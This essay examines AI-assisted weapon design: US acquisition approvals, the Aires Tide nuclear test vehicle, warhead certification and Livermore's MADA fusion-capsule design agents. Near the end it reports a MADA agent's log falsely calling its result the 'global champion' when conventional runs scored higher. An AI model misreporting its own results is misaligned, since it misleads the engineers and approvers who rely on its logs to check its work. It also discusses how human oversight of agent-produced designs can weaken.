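# Weapon designs proposed by AI: testing, human approval and responsibility

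## From requirement to approval: how weapons are designed and who signs

Armed forces get new weapons through a long series of decisions. A military service writes down what it needs, engineers (mostly at private contractors) design a weapon to meet that need, crews test whether it works, and at set points an official decides whether the programme continues. Defence laboratories and contractors now use artificial intelligence for the design step. Software generates candidate shapes, estimates how each would perform and sometimes revises them on its own, while people choose among the results and sign off on them.

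An official who signs for a missile relies on engineers to explain why it was designed the way it was, rather than checking every weld and dimension. When software made some of the design choices, it is less clear what the official's approval is based on, or who should be held responsible if the missile kills the wrong people. Existing rules help only partly, because most rules on AI and weapons were written for AI that operates inside a weapon.

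### From a written need to a fielded missile

The United States publishes its procedures in some detail, and a hypothetical example shows how they work. Suppose the US Army wants a guided missile that two soldiers can carry and that can shoot down small drones. The Army's written requirement says that the missile and launcher must together weigh no more than 9 kilograms, have a range of 4 kilometres, and fire reliably between −30 and 50 °C.

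The Department of Defense's *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020) sets out the route for large programmes. It starts with a formal decision to look for new equipment. Analysts then compare ways of meeting the need (a gun, a jammer, a missile, something already on the market), and the programme settles on a concept. If the concept is a missile, the design at this stage is a sketch with a cost estimate.

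Three decisions, called Milestones A, B and C, divide the rest of the process. Milestone A begins a phase of work on the riskiest technologies, here perhaps the seeker, the sensor in the nose that finds the drone. Several companies normally compete in this phase, which also includes a review of the preliminary design. Milestone B commits the department to full development. Engineers then complete the detailed design, including every dimension, material and line of code. At the critical design review, the programme decides whether that design is mature enough to start building prototypes.

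In developmental testing, engineers then check whether the prototype meets its specification. For example, they chill the missile to −30 °C, fire it and measure how far it flies. Milestone C allows a small first production run, and operational testing follows. Federal law, as published on govinfo, defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to establish whether a weapon is fit "for use in combat by typical military users". The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires trained operators, equipment representative of what the factory will deliver, and realistic threats and extremes of environment. A missile can meet every line of its specification and still fail operational testing, for instance if soldiers wearing winter gloves can't work the battery latch.

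The largest programmes, and others on a special oversight list, must have a report from a Pentagon test director before production grows beyond the first small run. The director, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, reports on whether the weapon is effective, suitable and survivable. If the results are good enough, full production begins, units receive the missile and the programme office looks after it until disposal.

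One official, the milestone decision authority, makes the decisions at these points. The Department of Defense calls this person "the sole and final decision authority"; boards and staff may only advise. Who holds the post depends mainly on the programme's cost. Programmes expected to spend more than $525 million, in 2020 dollars, on research, development and testing count as major and go to a very senior official, while smaller ones go to lower-ranking officials.

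Real programmes often depart from this path. Ships and spacecraft are so expensive that the first one built may be used for testing and then go into service. Separate routes exist for rapid prototyping and for urgent needs, and decision authorities have wide freedom to tailor the phases. The name of a stage alone is therefore not enough to establish how much testing took place.

The process is also slow, which explains some of the appeal of AI design tools. A new American weapon takes 12 years on average to reach the troops, according to *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. GAO blames problems such as poor use of feedback from users and difficulty sharing data. Faster design software would not obviously fix either problem, and it does not shorten physical tests such as a week of cold-weather firings.

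As part of an ongoing reform, the Pentagon has renamed its acquisition system the Warfighting Acquisition System (Edwards 2026, *Air Force Rolls Out Hegseth's Warfighting Acquisition System*). It also replaced its process for setting joint requirements in January 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), the Pentagon's school for procurement staff. The log lists no replacement for the instructions on major programmes, engineering or operational testing, so the sequence above still seems to apply.

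### The approvals along the way

At a milestone, the department decides whether to pay for the next phase, based mostly on readiness and money. The missile also needs four narrower approvals. These draw on different expertise and can reach different conclusions about the same missile, which may be well engineered but unlawful, or lawful but too dangerous to store.

The most frequent review is the engineering design review, which checks whether the design is sound and mature enough for the next step. Under the Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), the programme manager holds a series of these reviews, from the requirements through the preliminary and critical designs to readiness for production. Because the manager has reasons to want the design to pass, the instruction also calls for review teams that are free of influence from the programme office. Major programmes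 also get a separate technical risk assessment, and someone outside the programme's chain of command must approve it.

Engineers cannot remove every hazard from a missile. Its rocket motor might ignite in a hot truck, for example. In safety risk acceptance, they eliminate the hazards they can, rate the rest, and ask whether someone with the proper authority will accept the remaining risk before people are exposed to it. Greater risks require approval from more senior officials. A programme manager can accept low and medium risks, an executive above the manager can accept serious ones, and the top acquisition official of the service or the department can accept high ones. The Air Force is moving from "program executive officers" to "portfolio acquisition executives" at the level above the programme manager, as Eglin Air Force Base's *DAF puts acquisition on wartime footing* describes.

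Lawyers ask whether armed forces could use the weapon lawfully. Many states must carry out this legal weapons review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol and reviews weapons under its own rules. Although the treaty duty applies from the earliest study of a weapon, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) reports from Australian experience that reviews typically occur late in acquisition, leaving little room for lawyers and designers to go back and forth.

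The remaining approval applies only to some weapons. US policy classes the missile as an autonomous weapon system if, once switched on, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Under DoD Directive 3000.09, senior Pentagon officials must review certain weapons of this class to check whether people keep enough judgment over the use of force. A missile that flies only at the drone its operator picked would not normally need this review.

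None of these approvals depends on where a design came from. The closest rule is in the Department of Defense's engineering instruction, which requires an audit trail of design decisions and later modifications. That trail could be very useful for a design that software produced, if it includes the reasons for each decision. The instruction dates from 2020 and does not mention AI. Under it, programmes are to count automatically generated software when they estimate the size of a coding job, but it has no equivalent provision for automatically generated hardware.

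### What the design software does

In generative design, software produces many candidate designs from stated requirements, and people or simulations choose among them. For example, engineers might describe the missile's outer shape with a list of a dozen numbers, $x$, such as fin length, fin sweep and the curve of the nose. A physics simulation computes the drag, $f(x)$. The software varies $x$ within the limits the engineers set and looks for a shape with low drag that keeps the missile stable and under 9 kilograms.

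The trouble is time. If one simulation takes six hours, then 100,000 candidates take 600,000 hours, which is about 68 years on a single machine. So engineers run perhaps 500 simulations, spread across the range of shapes, and fit a statistical model to the results. This surrogate model, or emulator, gives an approximate answer $\hat{f}(x)$ in a fraction of a second, and the software searches with that instead. (All these figures are illustrative.)

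Surrogates are least reliable for shapes unlike those in the 500 runs. A search for the lowest predicted drag also tends to pick designs whose drag the surrogate underestimates. Engineers therefore usually check the finalists in the slow simulation and then test real hardware, because the slow simulation is also a model. They distinguish verification, which establishes that a design meets its specification, from validation, which establishes that the design, or the model behind it, matches reality. A missile shape can pass verification against a simulation that nobody has validated for supersonic flight at −30 °C.

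Down-selection means cutting a large set of candidate designs to the few that get further study. For example, 100,000 shapes might be cut to 20, and then to the three that engineers choose among at a meeting. Much of the deciding happens before that meeting, because a scoring rule has already rejected the other 99,997. If the rule gave no weight to how easily a fin cracks when somebody drops the launcher, it may have eliminated a tougher fin that no one ever saw.

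A design agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that proposes a design, runs simulations on it and revises it. For the missile, an agent might write the input file for the airflow simulation, run the simulation, find from the output that the tail is unstable, and enlarge the fins. It might repeat this cycle hundreds of times.

AI can therefore be involved in a design to quite different degrees, and "designed with AI" covers all of them:

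- *Optimising a human concept.* Engineers have already decided on four fins at the tail, and the software finds the best dimensions.
- *Proposing candidates.* Engineers supply the requirements and the software suggests layouts, including some that no one on the team had thought of. People still decide which to pursue.
- *Running the propose-simulate-revise loop.* The agent also decides what to try next, what to make of a strange result and, within its budget, when to stop.

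The boundaries are blurry, and one programme can use all three on different parts. How much the software did matters mainly at the design review. Suppose a reviewer asks why the fins are swept back. An engineer who chose the layout and let software tune it can answer from her own reasoning. If the software proposed the layout, she can at least explain why she preferred it to the others. If an agent ran the loop, the explanation may exist only as a log of several hundred trials, which she may be reading for the first time along with the reviewer. The agent's design might be better, and an agent that logs everything could leave a fuller record than some engineers do. But the reviewer has to rely more on tests, because there is less human reasoning to question.

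### AI that designs a weapon and AI inside one

An AI designer does its work before the weapon exists, and the finished weapon may contain no AI. The designers of Aires Tide, a nuclear test vehicle, used a commercial AI model in their design work.

AI inside a weapon operates in the field. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, suggest looking at each of a weapon's functions separately: mobility, navigation, targeting and triggering. Their example of autonomous targeting is the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun, which uses motion detectors to find targets, although its trigger is not autonomous. Precision-guided munitions move and trigger autonomously, but their targeting is not autonomous. Some AI used in the field is not part of a weapon. Athena AI, the Australian system that Roberson and colleagues describe, recognises people and objects that soldiers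 may not attack, such as someone surrendering, and alerts the operator.

An AI agent could design the hypothetical missile's airframe, and the missile's seeker could choose for itself which drone in a swarm to attack. Under US policy, the seeker's choice would make the missile an autonomous weapon, whether a person or AI designed the airframe. If the seeker did not choose the target, the missile would not be an autonomous weapon, however much AI contributed to its shape.

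The two kinds of AI also fail differently. A mistake in the airframe design is present in every missile built from it, so a test firing under the relevant conditions has a fair chance of exposing it. The seeker's mistakes depend on the scene in front of the missile, and testers cannot reproduce every scene.

Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, where a person can step in during an attack, from control by design, where people shape the weapon's behaviour beforehand through engineering and testing. They find that American policy relies heavily on control by design. If so, a targeting system designed by an AI agent would be a harder case than AI targeting or AI design alone, because the people who were supposed to build human judgment into the weapon would have handed part of that job to AI too.

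### What to ask of any case

Suppose the missile reaches the troops, a fin cracks in the cold, and the missile veers into a farmhouse. An investigator would first want to know exactly which decisions the AI made. These could include choosing the fin's thickness, proposing the whole layout or rejecting tougher alternatives. The investigator would also have to find out what limits people had set for the software.

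The evidence that reaches an approver may be a surrogate model's prediction, a slow simulation, a bench test or a live firing at −30 °C. These are very different grounds for a signature, but a summary slide can make them look alike. In a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, American diplomats said that an operator who reflexively approves the strikes a weapon recommends "would be exercising little, if any, judgment over the use of force". The same worry applies to an engineer who approves whichever design ranks first.

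The people who sign for a missile approve different things. The official who accepts the risk of a motor fire does not vouch for the fins, and the lawyer who finds the missile lawful probably assumes that it will fly straight.

Those who might be responsible for the harm include the contractor, the official who approved the design, the government that bought the missile and the company that supplied the AI model. Some philosophers and lawyers fear a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. In the farmhouse case, several people signed documents, but whether any of them can fairly be blamed for the fin depends on what each could have known about it when they signed.

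## Aires Tide: a nuclear test vehicle designed with a commercial AI model

Aires Tide is a test vehicle, an 11-foot metal cone full of sensors that carries no warhead. In flight, it records the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would undergo on the way to a target. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear warheads, announced it on 24 June 2026 and exhibited it on the National Mall in Washington. Engineers used a commercial AI model for part of the design. Nothing on board selects targets, so the questions it raises are only about the design work.

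According to Fox News' *Trump admin unveils 11-foot-tall, AI-designed nuclear test flight vehicle* (2026), the agency's administrator, Brandon Williams, compared the Aires Tide milestone to the Manhattan Project. He and the laboratories present the method as a way to design future weapons, including warheads. How well Aires Tide supports that claim depends on what the AI did, how the vehicle flew and who decided that the design was good enough.

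### From specifications to a printed cone

*This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026), an essay for the defence website War on the Rocks, gives the fullest public account of the process. Laboratory engineers entered specifications for the vehicle and its payloads and got thousands of initial options. Simulations on El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, then narrowed these down. Engineers and the AI model refined the design together over repeated rounds, and people made the final selection. Printing began once the model had generated a design that exceeded the flight requirements.

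Williams describes the people at the last step as "validating the design's faithfulness to the original requirements", which engineers would normally call verification. Most of the validation in the engineering sense had to wait for wind tunnel and flight tests.

Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia National Laboratories, said in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that his team connected the AI to the engineers' modelling and simulation tools so that it could run them itself. If an engineer wants a structure that holds the payload in a certain place without heating up during the flight, the AI runs models, checks and compares the results, and presents several options. Previously, an engineer would have set up each case by hand. This makes the system a design agent, but one with fairly limited autonomy, since engineers posed the problems and picked from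 the options.

Sandia is also more specific than Williams about which parts the AI worked on. According to Sandia Lab News' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* (2026), the team used AI tools to design the internal shape and structure, including where to put components such as sensors and power buses (the conductors that distribute electricity), and to help improve how the vehicle withstands heat and stress. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* adds that Livermore used AI to optimise the payload. Sandia does not credit the AI with the outer shape, and engineers were using cones for objects that re-enter the atmosphere long before language models existed.

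Williams says that the laboratories licensed a frontier commercial model, which he does not name, with safeguards specially configured for national security work, and that an industry team spent most of a year at Los Alamos National Laboratory loading it onto a supercomputer called Venado. SIGNAL calls the model "OpenAI Version 3". No OpenAI product has exactly that name, but it is probably o3, which OpenAI trained to reason in steps before answering. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August 2025 that o3 was running on Venado, which sits on a classified network and serves researchers from all three nuclear weapons laboratories. SIGNAL also calls the project's AI computer "ANATO", which looks like a mishearing of Venado, so "Version 3" could easily be a mishearing of o3. The forum post *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes a press report that an OpenAI representative had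 brought the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, with armed security.

The manufacturing was new as well. Sandia says the team printed a first prototype in carbon fibre composite in January 2026, along with several smaller versions. The final version is made of Inconel, an alloy of nickel, chromium and iron that stays strong when hot. The printer spreads a thin layer of metal powder, eight lasers fuse it where the design calls for solid metal, and the printer adds the next layer on top. To save time, the team printed the fuselage as seven rings nested inside each other, in a block only 18 inches high, then separated and assembled them. The printing took less than six days.

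### Seven times faster and 15 times cheaper

The NNSA (2026) claimed that the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. According to Sandia, the laboratories designed, built and tested several vehicles in about five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, and this would normally take about two years. By those figures, the work was only about five times faster. The NNSA may have counted only the manufacturing, but it has not published its calculation.

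The five-month figure also excludes flight testing. Sandia dropped a half-size version on 19 May, around seven months after the work began. If the two-year baseline includes flight testing, the speed-up falls to a factor of between three and four. Aerospace Testing International, a trade magazine, reported that engineers had flight-tested the vehicle within the five months, but the same article dates the drops to May.

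The cost claims are harder to assess. Deborah Frincke, a deputy director at Sandia, also says that the vehicles cost 15 times less. In his essay, Williams estimates "perhaps a tenfold reduction in cost per flight test" and says that ordinary test vehicles cost $1–2 million each. A fifteenth of that would be roughly $70,000 to $130,000. Both ratios could be right if one is for the vehicle and the other is for the whole test. Neither comes with a breakdown, so it is unclear whether the new method's costs include time on El Capitan, the licence for the model or the months that the industry team spent installing it.

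There are almost no independent checks of the official claims. Turner told SIGNAL that the laboratories can compare cost and time because they have data on similar jobs, so the comparison is Sandia's own. Trade and news reports have repeated the official figures. The least contested claim, that the object exists and is 11 feet tall, has the best outside support because anyone at the fair could look at it.

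Even if the totals are right, they do not show how much of the saving came from AI, because the project also changed the manufacturing method and how the vehicle got into the air. Turner said that standard manufacturing would have taken "forever", which suggests that the printer accounted for much of the saving. Cheap and frequent testing was also under way before Aires Tide. Gibson, in *Fine-tuning flight testing*, describes a Los Alamos rocket launch in June 2025 that a manager there praised for its low cost and high cadence. A fairer test of the AI would compare two teams with the same specifications and the same printer, only one of which had the model.

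### What flew at Dugway

The NNSA reports two successful flight tests of Aires Tide in May, in which scientists dropped "the vehicle" from 32,000 feet at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. According to SIGNAL, the team flew two versions smaller than the 11-foot cone from the National Mall, releasing them from a hydrogen balloon. This fits Sandia's description of a half-size model. None of these accounts describes a flight of the full-size Inconel vehicle.

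Aerospace engineers routinely test small models, and these returned useful data. They carried flight controls to keep the fall stable and sensors to measure shock and vibration. But a half-size structure heats up differently and vibrates at different frequencies than a full-size one, so engineers need a mathematical model to translate the results. The team recovered only one of the two vehicles, so it can inspect only that one for damage.

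A balloon drop is also much slower than the re-entry of a missile warhead. Without air resistance, an object that falls from height $h$ reaches a speed of $v = \sqrt{2gh}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a drop from 32,000 feet, or about 9,750 metres, this gives roughly 440 metres per second, a little above the speed of sound. Drag makes the real speed lower. A warhead from an intercontinental missile re-enters the atmosphere at around 7,000 metres per second, with some 250 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram as the drag-free drop. The drops could resemble the fall of a bomb from an aircraft but could not reproduce the heat of re-entry.

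The laboratories use rockets to test designs under re-entry conditions. *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* (Vigil, 2026) reports that Sandia used a small research rocket to collect re-entry vibration data for the first new US nuclear weapon under development in nearly 30 years. The Dugway flights are reasonable early evidence that the design method can produce a cone that flies, but they provide little evidence about whether it can produce one that survives the conditions a missile warhead faces.

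### The machine as principal designer

Williams writes in War on the Rocks that Aires Tide's "principal designer was another machine". In the NNSA's announcement, he says that the agency is working faster "while keeping human judgment firmly at the center".

Both statements can be true if designing means generating options and judgment means choosing among them, but they support different selling points. The first comes from a passage about scarce engineering talent, where Williams contrasts Aires Tide with Tallboy, a British Second World War bomb that depended on the genius of one engineer, Barnes Wallis. If the new method needs less of that talent, fewer people will have thought hard about the reasons for the design, and those are the people whose judgment is supposed to be at the centre.

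Turner is more optimistic. He says engineers used to spend nearly all their time setting up simulations and can now spend it on engineering. If they use that time to question the options, human judgment could play a larger part than before. His account and Sandia's description of what the AI laid out make the "principal designer" line look exaggerated. Engineers wrote the specifications, connected the tools and chose among the results, and the AI seems to have worked mostly on the inside of the cone. The second statement is therefore more believable, at least for this vehicle.

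The claim that people chose the design would be easier to believe if the NNSA had published a record of the choice. It has not said who accepted the final design, what criteria they used, how many finalists they saw or what the rejected designs looked like. Simulations on El Capitan eliminated most of the thousands of options before people chose, so the scoring rule in those simulations determined much of the selection. Engineers applied their judgment to the whole set if they wrote that rule carefully and looked through a sample of the rejects, but only to the last few designs if they accepted a default score.

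Some of the silence is due to secrecy. The model ran on classified computers cut off from outside networks, and only the US government can see its outputs. The laboratories may well hold a full record. Turner told SIGNAL that one of the hardest parts of the project was the "digital thread", the shared design files that link the work of several sites. A good digital thread would let a reviewer trace a bracket back to the simulation that supported its choice and the engineer who accepted it.

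The stakes of a mistake were modest. A badly designed cone might have broken up over a desert range, and the laboratories would have lost some data. Aires Tide did not need the approvals that a weapon needs, and its flight without them is not a precedent for hardware that carries a warhead.

### How the United States certifies warheads without exploding them

Aires Tide is the first demonstration of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to link the Energy Department's supercomputers, data and AI tools. Sandia says work on the vehicle began in October, shortly before the mission was launched. Williams writes that Genesis will be used to improve warhead designs, discover new materials and speed up production. Scientific American reports that AI will also search the department's archive of old weapons data, some of it in handwritten notes and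 on photographic film.

A warhead is much harder to approve than a test cone, partly because it can't be tested by detonating it. The United States stopped nuclear explosive testing in 1992 and has since relied on what it calls stockpile stewardship. Engineers take warheads apart to look for ageing, fly replicas without the fissile material, and run experiments on parts of the weapon. At Los Alamos, for example, giant X-ray machines photograph mock-ups as explosives crush them. Scientists combine these results in computer simulations, which they check against records of more than a thousand past nuclear tests.

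Before a new or modified warhead enters the stockpile, the directors of the laboratories that designed it use this evidence to certify that it meets the military's requirements. Los Alamos and Livermore are responsible for the nuclear explosive parts, and Sandia for most of the rest. The requirements cover safety as well as performance. If the high explosive in a warhead detonates at any single point, for instance in a crash, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must be below one in a million.

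The annual assessment comes next. Federal law requires the three laboratory directors to report every year on the safety, reliability and performance of each warhead type their laboratory is responsible for. They must also say whether a nuclear explosive test is necessary to resolve any problem. Each director uses "red teams", groups of experts that include people from the other laboratories, to challenge the assessment. The head of US Strategic Command, whose forces would use the weapons, writes a separate one. The Secretaries of Energy and Defense must pass all these reports to the president unchanged, and the president sends them to Congress. The directors' reports are often called letters, and they give the president each director's own judgment of whether the weapons work.

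To reach that judgment, the laboratories compare margins with uncertainties. Suppose that some stage of a warhead must deliver at least 100 units of energy for the next stage to work, and that simulations predict 140. The margin $M$ is 40. If the combined uncertainty $U$ in the prediction and the threshold is 20, the ratio $M/U$ is 2, and the scientists have some room for error. If the ratio approaches 1, they have a problem. (These numbers are invented, and real assessments track many such quantities.)

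### What an AI-proposed warhead change would require

Now suppose that an AI system proposes a change to that stage, and the simulations predict 160 units instead of 140. The margin rises from 40 to 60, but the uncertainty may rise too. It was only 20 for the old design because that design resembled ones that the United States had exploded many times. Nobody has exploded anything much like the new one. If its uncertainty is 50, $M/U$ falls from 2 to 1.2, and the new design is harder to certify despite its larger margin. The predicted 160 may also be too high, for the same reason that a search for low drag can pick a shape whose drag is underestimated.

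This does not rule out AI in warhead design. Engineers could tell the software to maximise $M/U$ instead of raw performance, which would keep it close to designs with a test history. AI might also find an old test record that reduces the uncertainty, or a failure that human designers had missed. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has worked on related problems since 2019 in its Vidya project, which develops machine learning to support decisions about the stockpile. The laboratory lists "validated and explainable" machine learning among the project's aims. Used cautiously, though, these tools would probably produce modest changes, whereas Williams writes about quickly fielding bespoke nuclear weapons.

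The director who signs would also need people who can explain the change. Like the engineer asked about the missile's swept fins, the physicists might have to work out the reasons afterwards. That could be enough if they can predict how the design would respond to small variations and confirm their predictions in experiments.

Peer review between laboratories might weaken too. It works partly because Los Alamos and Livermore have separate staff and simulation codes, so they are less likely to make the same mistake. But researchers from all the weapons laboratories can use the same OpenAI model on Venado, a shared computer. If one laboratory designs with that model and another uses it to check the work, both could miss an error in the model. All three laboratories also collaborated on Aires Tide, so none of them could act as an outside reviewer. This hardly matters for a demonstration, but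 a warhead programme organised in the same way would lose some of the independence that red teams are meant to provide.

A stockpile with more unfamiliar designs also carries a political risk. The directors must say each year whether a nuclear test is necessary, and such a stockpile would make it harder for them to keep answering no. Scientific American notes that, at least for now, the new data for Genesis will not come from nuclear weapon tests.

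### The case for speed and the call for fail-safe reviews

In remarks published by a Livermore research centre, Williams (2026) argued that the United States has little time to design, build, flight test and certify new nuclear systems if they are to influence its adversaries' decisions. He added that if the country can field tailored weapons quickly, rivals will have less reason to seek an advantage with novel weapons of their own.

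That last step is doubtful. Rivals might give up, but they might also conclude that they need the same tools, and the United States is not the only country with commercial AI models and metal printers. The Manhattan Project, which Williams uses as a comparison, did not make the Soviet Union give up. It tested its first atomic bomb four years after the first American test.

His more practical argument is better. The laboratories depend on the armed services' crowded schedule of flight tests, and each conventional test vehicle is expensive. With cheap vehicles of their own, the laboratories could fly more often and measure more. More measurements would reduce the uncertainties in the annual assessment, even if AI never designed a warhead.

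The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, makes the main call for caution. Its *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* asks all nuclear-armed states to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks on whether nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The organisation argues that AI may undermine assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that systems behave largely as designed and can be adequately tested. It adds that people who build frontier models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

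Most of its examples concern operations, such as intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support. Williams would reply that design is different. He thinks AI can do good in designing and building warheads, but that decisions to use them belong to the president alone. The distinction is sound, but it does not settle the safety question. Presidential control cannot prevent an accidental detonation, because nobody decides to cause one. Preventing it depends on the warhead's design and handling procedures, and an AI-proposed change could affect the design.

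*AI-Designed Nuclear Test Flight Vehicle Unveiled by Trump Administration*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, labels the project an "AI Hazard" that could plausibly lead to accidents or escalation. This criticism is weaker because the entry adds no evidence about the vehicle, and an AI system generated both the label and the reasoning. The entry also carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

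The existing red teams already do part of what the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants by challenging the laboratories' conclusions every year. But their members come largely from the same laboratories, which now have a shared interest in showing that AI design works. An independent review would add people without that interest, though they would need security clearances and enough knowledge of both warheads and AI. Aires Tide would be a good project for trying such a review. Cleared outsiders could compare the predicted heat and vibration with the Dugway measurements, rerun the down-selection with a different scoring rule, and ask the engineers to explain the chosen layout, without needing access to any warhead design.

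## Livermore's design agents for fusion capsules: the published experiments

Most of what the AI did for Aires Tide is secret. Lawrence Livermore, one of the three laboratories behind that vehicle, has published far more about another design system, the Multi-Agent Design Assistant (MADA), a group of AI agents that divide the work. Two papers, from October 2025 and March 2026, describe its experiments.

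The published experiments are fusion research. Fusion capsules are not weapons, and they do nothing without a laser the size of a large building. A capsule is a tiny sphere filled with two heavy forms of hydrogen. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility, the laser heats the inside of a small metal container that holds the capsule. The container gives off X-rays, which blast away the capsule's outer layer, and the recoil crushes the fuel. If the fuel gets hot and dense enough, it ignites, meaning that fusion reactions heat it faster than it can cool.

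The experiments are still relevant to weapon design because Livermore also designs nuclear warheads. The laser supports that work by briefly creating, on a tiny scale, some of the conditions inside an exploding weapon. Researchers from Sandia and Los Alamos co-wrote both papers. One of MADA's agents also has a tool for drawing shaped charges, which are explosives that squeeze metal into a fast jet, used in anti-tank warheads and oil wells. Neither paper reports a design for a shaped charge or a nuclear weapon, so the experiments are evidence of how such agents work, but not of what they have contributed to the stockpile.

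### What each agent does

*Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing* (Menon, Jekel and colleagues, 2026) describes three specialised agents. A researcher types in a goal in ordinary English, along with the quantities the system may vary and the limits on each. The geometry agent then draws the object and divides it into a mesh, the grid of small cells used in the simulation. The inverse design agent, which works back from the desired result to an object that would produce it, picks a first batch of candidates. The job management agent sends the simulations to the supercomputer and tracks them. When they finish, the inverse design agent scores and ranks the candidates and proposes the next batch. A planning component decides which agent acts next.

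The agents are language models, but the physics comes from conventional simulation codes. In *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy*, Shachar, Sterbentz and colleagues (2025) say they gave each agent a limited set of tools instead of letting it write and run arbitrary code, because this made the system more reliable.

The geometry agent has more freedom, since it writes scripts for the drawing software. It looks up commands in the manual. It also receives a text list of every point, edge and surface, because language models often miss details in pictures of a shape. For one of the two drawing programs, Menon and colleagues compare the agent's script with one that a person wrote and check whether the two shapes fill roughly the same box. This check would catch a part of the wrong size but could miss differences inside the box. Menon and colleagues call some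 failures "inevitable" and rely on clear error messages so that the agent can try again.

People can intervene at several points. They set the goal and limits at the start, may look at intermediate results and redirect the search, and can continue, change strategy or stop after each round. In sample exchanges from the 2025 paper, the agent reports on a batch and offers to run another, and the user decides. But MADA can also run without these interventions. Neither paper specifies what a person must examine before agreeing to another round, so a user could approve one without reading the ranked table carefully.

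### How the surrogate model enters the loop

To speed up the search, MADA can build a surrogate model. For the capsules, the job management agent typically runs about 3,000 simulations, and a training tool called Professor fits a neural network to the results. Training takes about an hour. The network then predicts how density, temperature and other quantities change throughout the implosion for a capsule that nobody has simulated.

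A researcher can explore these predictions by moving sliders. The agent can view plots of them and decide what to try next, or it can hand the search to a conventional optimisation program. In one of the 2026 experiments, a full simulation took about 20 minutes, while a surrogate for a related problem took a fraction of a second per design.

### Simulated ignition

In the 2025 experiment, the agent ran on a frontier reasoning model and had to find a capsule that would ignite. It tried about 180 capsules in nine rounds of 20 and judged them by the surrogate's predictions. A capsule succeeded if its predicted temperature and density crossed a theoretical threshold for runaway burning. One capsule succeeded in the first round, 15 in the second, and all 20 in the last.

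Eight capsules in the first batch returned no result, and the cause remains unclear. The agent suggested that the solver, the part of a simulation that works through the physics equations, had failed at extreme dimensions. That diagnosis is odd because Shachar and colleagues say the scores came from the surrogate, which doesn't solve those equations.

The researchers also did not compare the agent with another method. They say that a more traditional optimiser would have succeeded too, and that the agent's advantages are flexibility and the ability to explain itself. This claim is modest and probably fair. They also caution that maximising a single goal, such as total energy, can produce a capsule that stops working after a small change, so human designers usually weigh several goals at once.

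"Ignition" here means only that a curve in the surrogate's output crossed a line on a graph. Nobody built the capsule or fired a laser at it, and Shachar and colleagues do not report running the winning design through the full simulation code. The training simulations were also one-dimensional, so they treated each capsule as a perfect sphere. Real capsules have small bumps, which are one of the main reasons implosions fail.

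### Three experiments on jets

The 2026 experiments deal with those bumps. Small bumps on the boundary between two materials can grow into long jets when a shock wave crosses it. Physicists call this the Richtmyer–Meshkov instability, and in a capsule it can contaminate the fuel enough to prevent ignition. All the agents used OpenAI's o3, probably the same model that helped with Aires Tide.

In the first experiment, the agents ran the whole loop with full simulations. They had to find a starting pattern of energy in a block of metal that would quickly push forward the boundary between the metal and a piece of plastic while keeping the boundary smooth. They ran two rounds of 20 simulations. The best configuration scored 3.7, 10 percent better than the starting configuration's 4.1 (lower is better). The work took about 40 minutes. Menon and colleagues say a comparable study typically takes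 an expert days, but they did not time one.

The experiments also did not compare the agents with a simpler search. The first 20 designs came from a standard sampling method that spreads points evenly over the possibilities, and a short program could have concentrated the next 20 around the best of them. It is therefore hard to tell how much the language model's reasoning added to the result, although the model clearly saved someone the work of setting up 40 simulations. The write-up is also inconsistent about the metal, which is steel in one paragraph and copper in another. This hardly matters in a demonstration, but it would matter to an official approving real hardware.

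The other two experiments used an existing surrogate and no new simulations. In both, one copper plate strikes another, and the agent can change the shape of the struck plate's far surface. It had to minimise the jets in one experiment and maximise them in the other. The agent attempted each task five times, typically making nearly 30 evaluations over three rounds. Menon and colleagues compared these attempts with 100 earlier runs of L-BFGS-B, a standard algorithm that repeatedly steps in the direction of improvement. Each of those runs started from a random shape.

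On the minimisation problem, all five of the agent's attempts matched the best result of the 100 conventional runs in fewer than 40 evaluations, and the agent usually beat any single conventional run. However, the problem was fairly easy. A flat surface has no bumps to grow, so a physicist would guess the answer immediately, and a language model could too.

When maximising, the agent settled on a shape that scored 277. Many of the conventional runs did the same, but others found a higher score. In its log, the agent nevertheless called its shape the "global champion". Menon and colleagues value these logs because experts can use them to verify the agent's logic. The logs are more readable than the output of L-BFGS-B, but this one wrongly reports that the search succeeded, and an expert could not have discovered the error from the log alone.

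Menon and colleagues expected from the physics that the most uneven surface would produce the largest jets, and the agent chose that surface. The conventional runs that scored higher used a different shape, so either copper behaves in a surprising way or the surrogate is wrong for that shape. A full simulation of both shapes would help to settle the question, but Menon and colleagues do not report one.

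### How good is the language model's physics?

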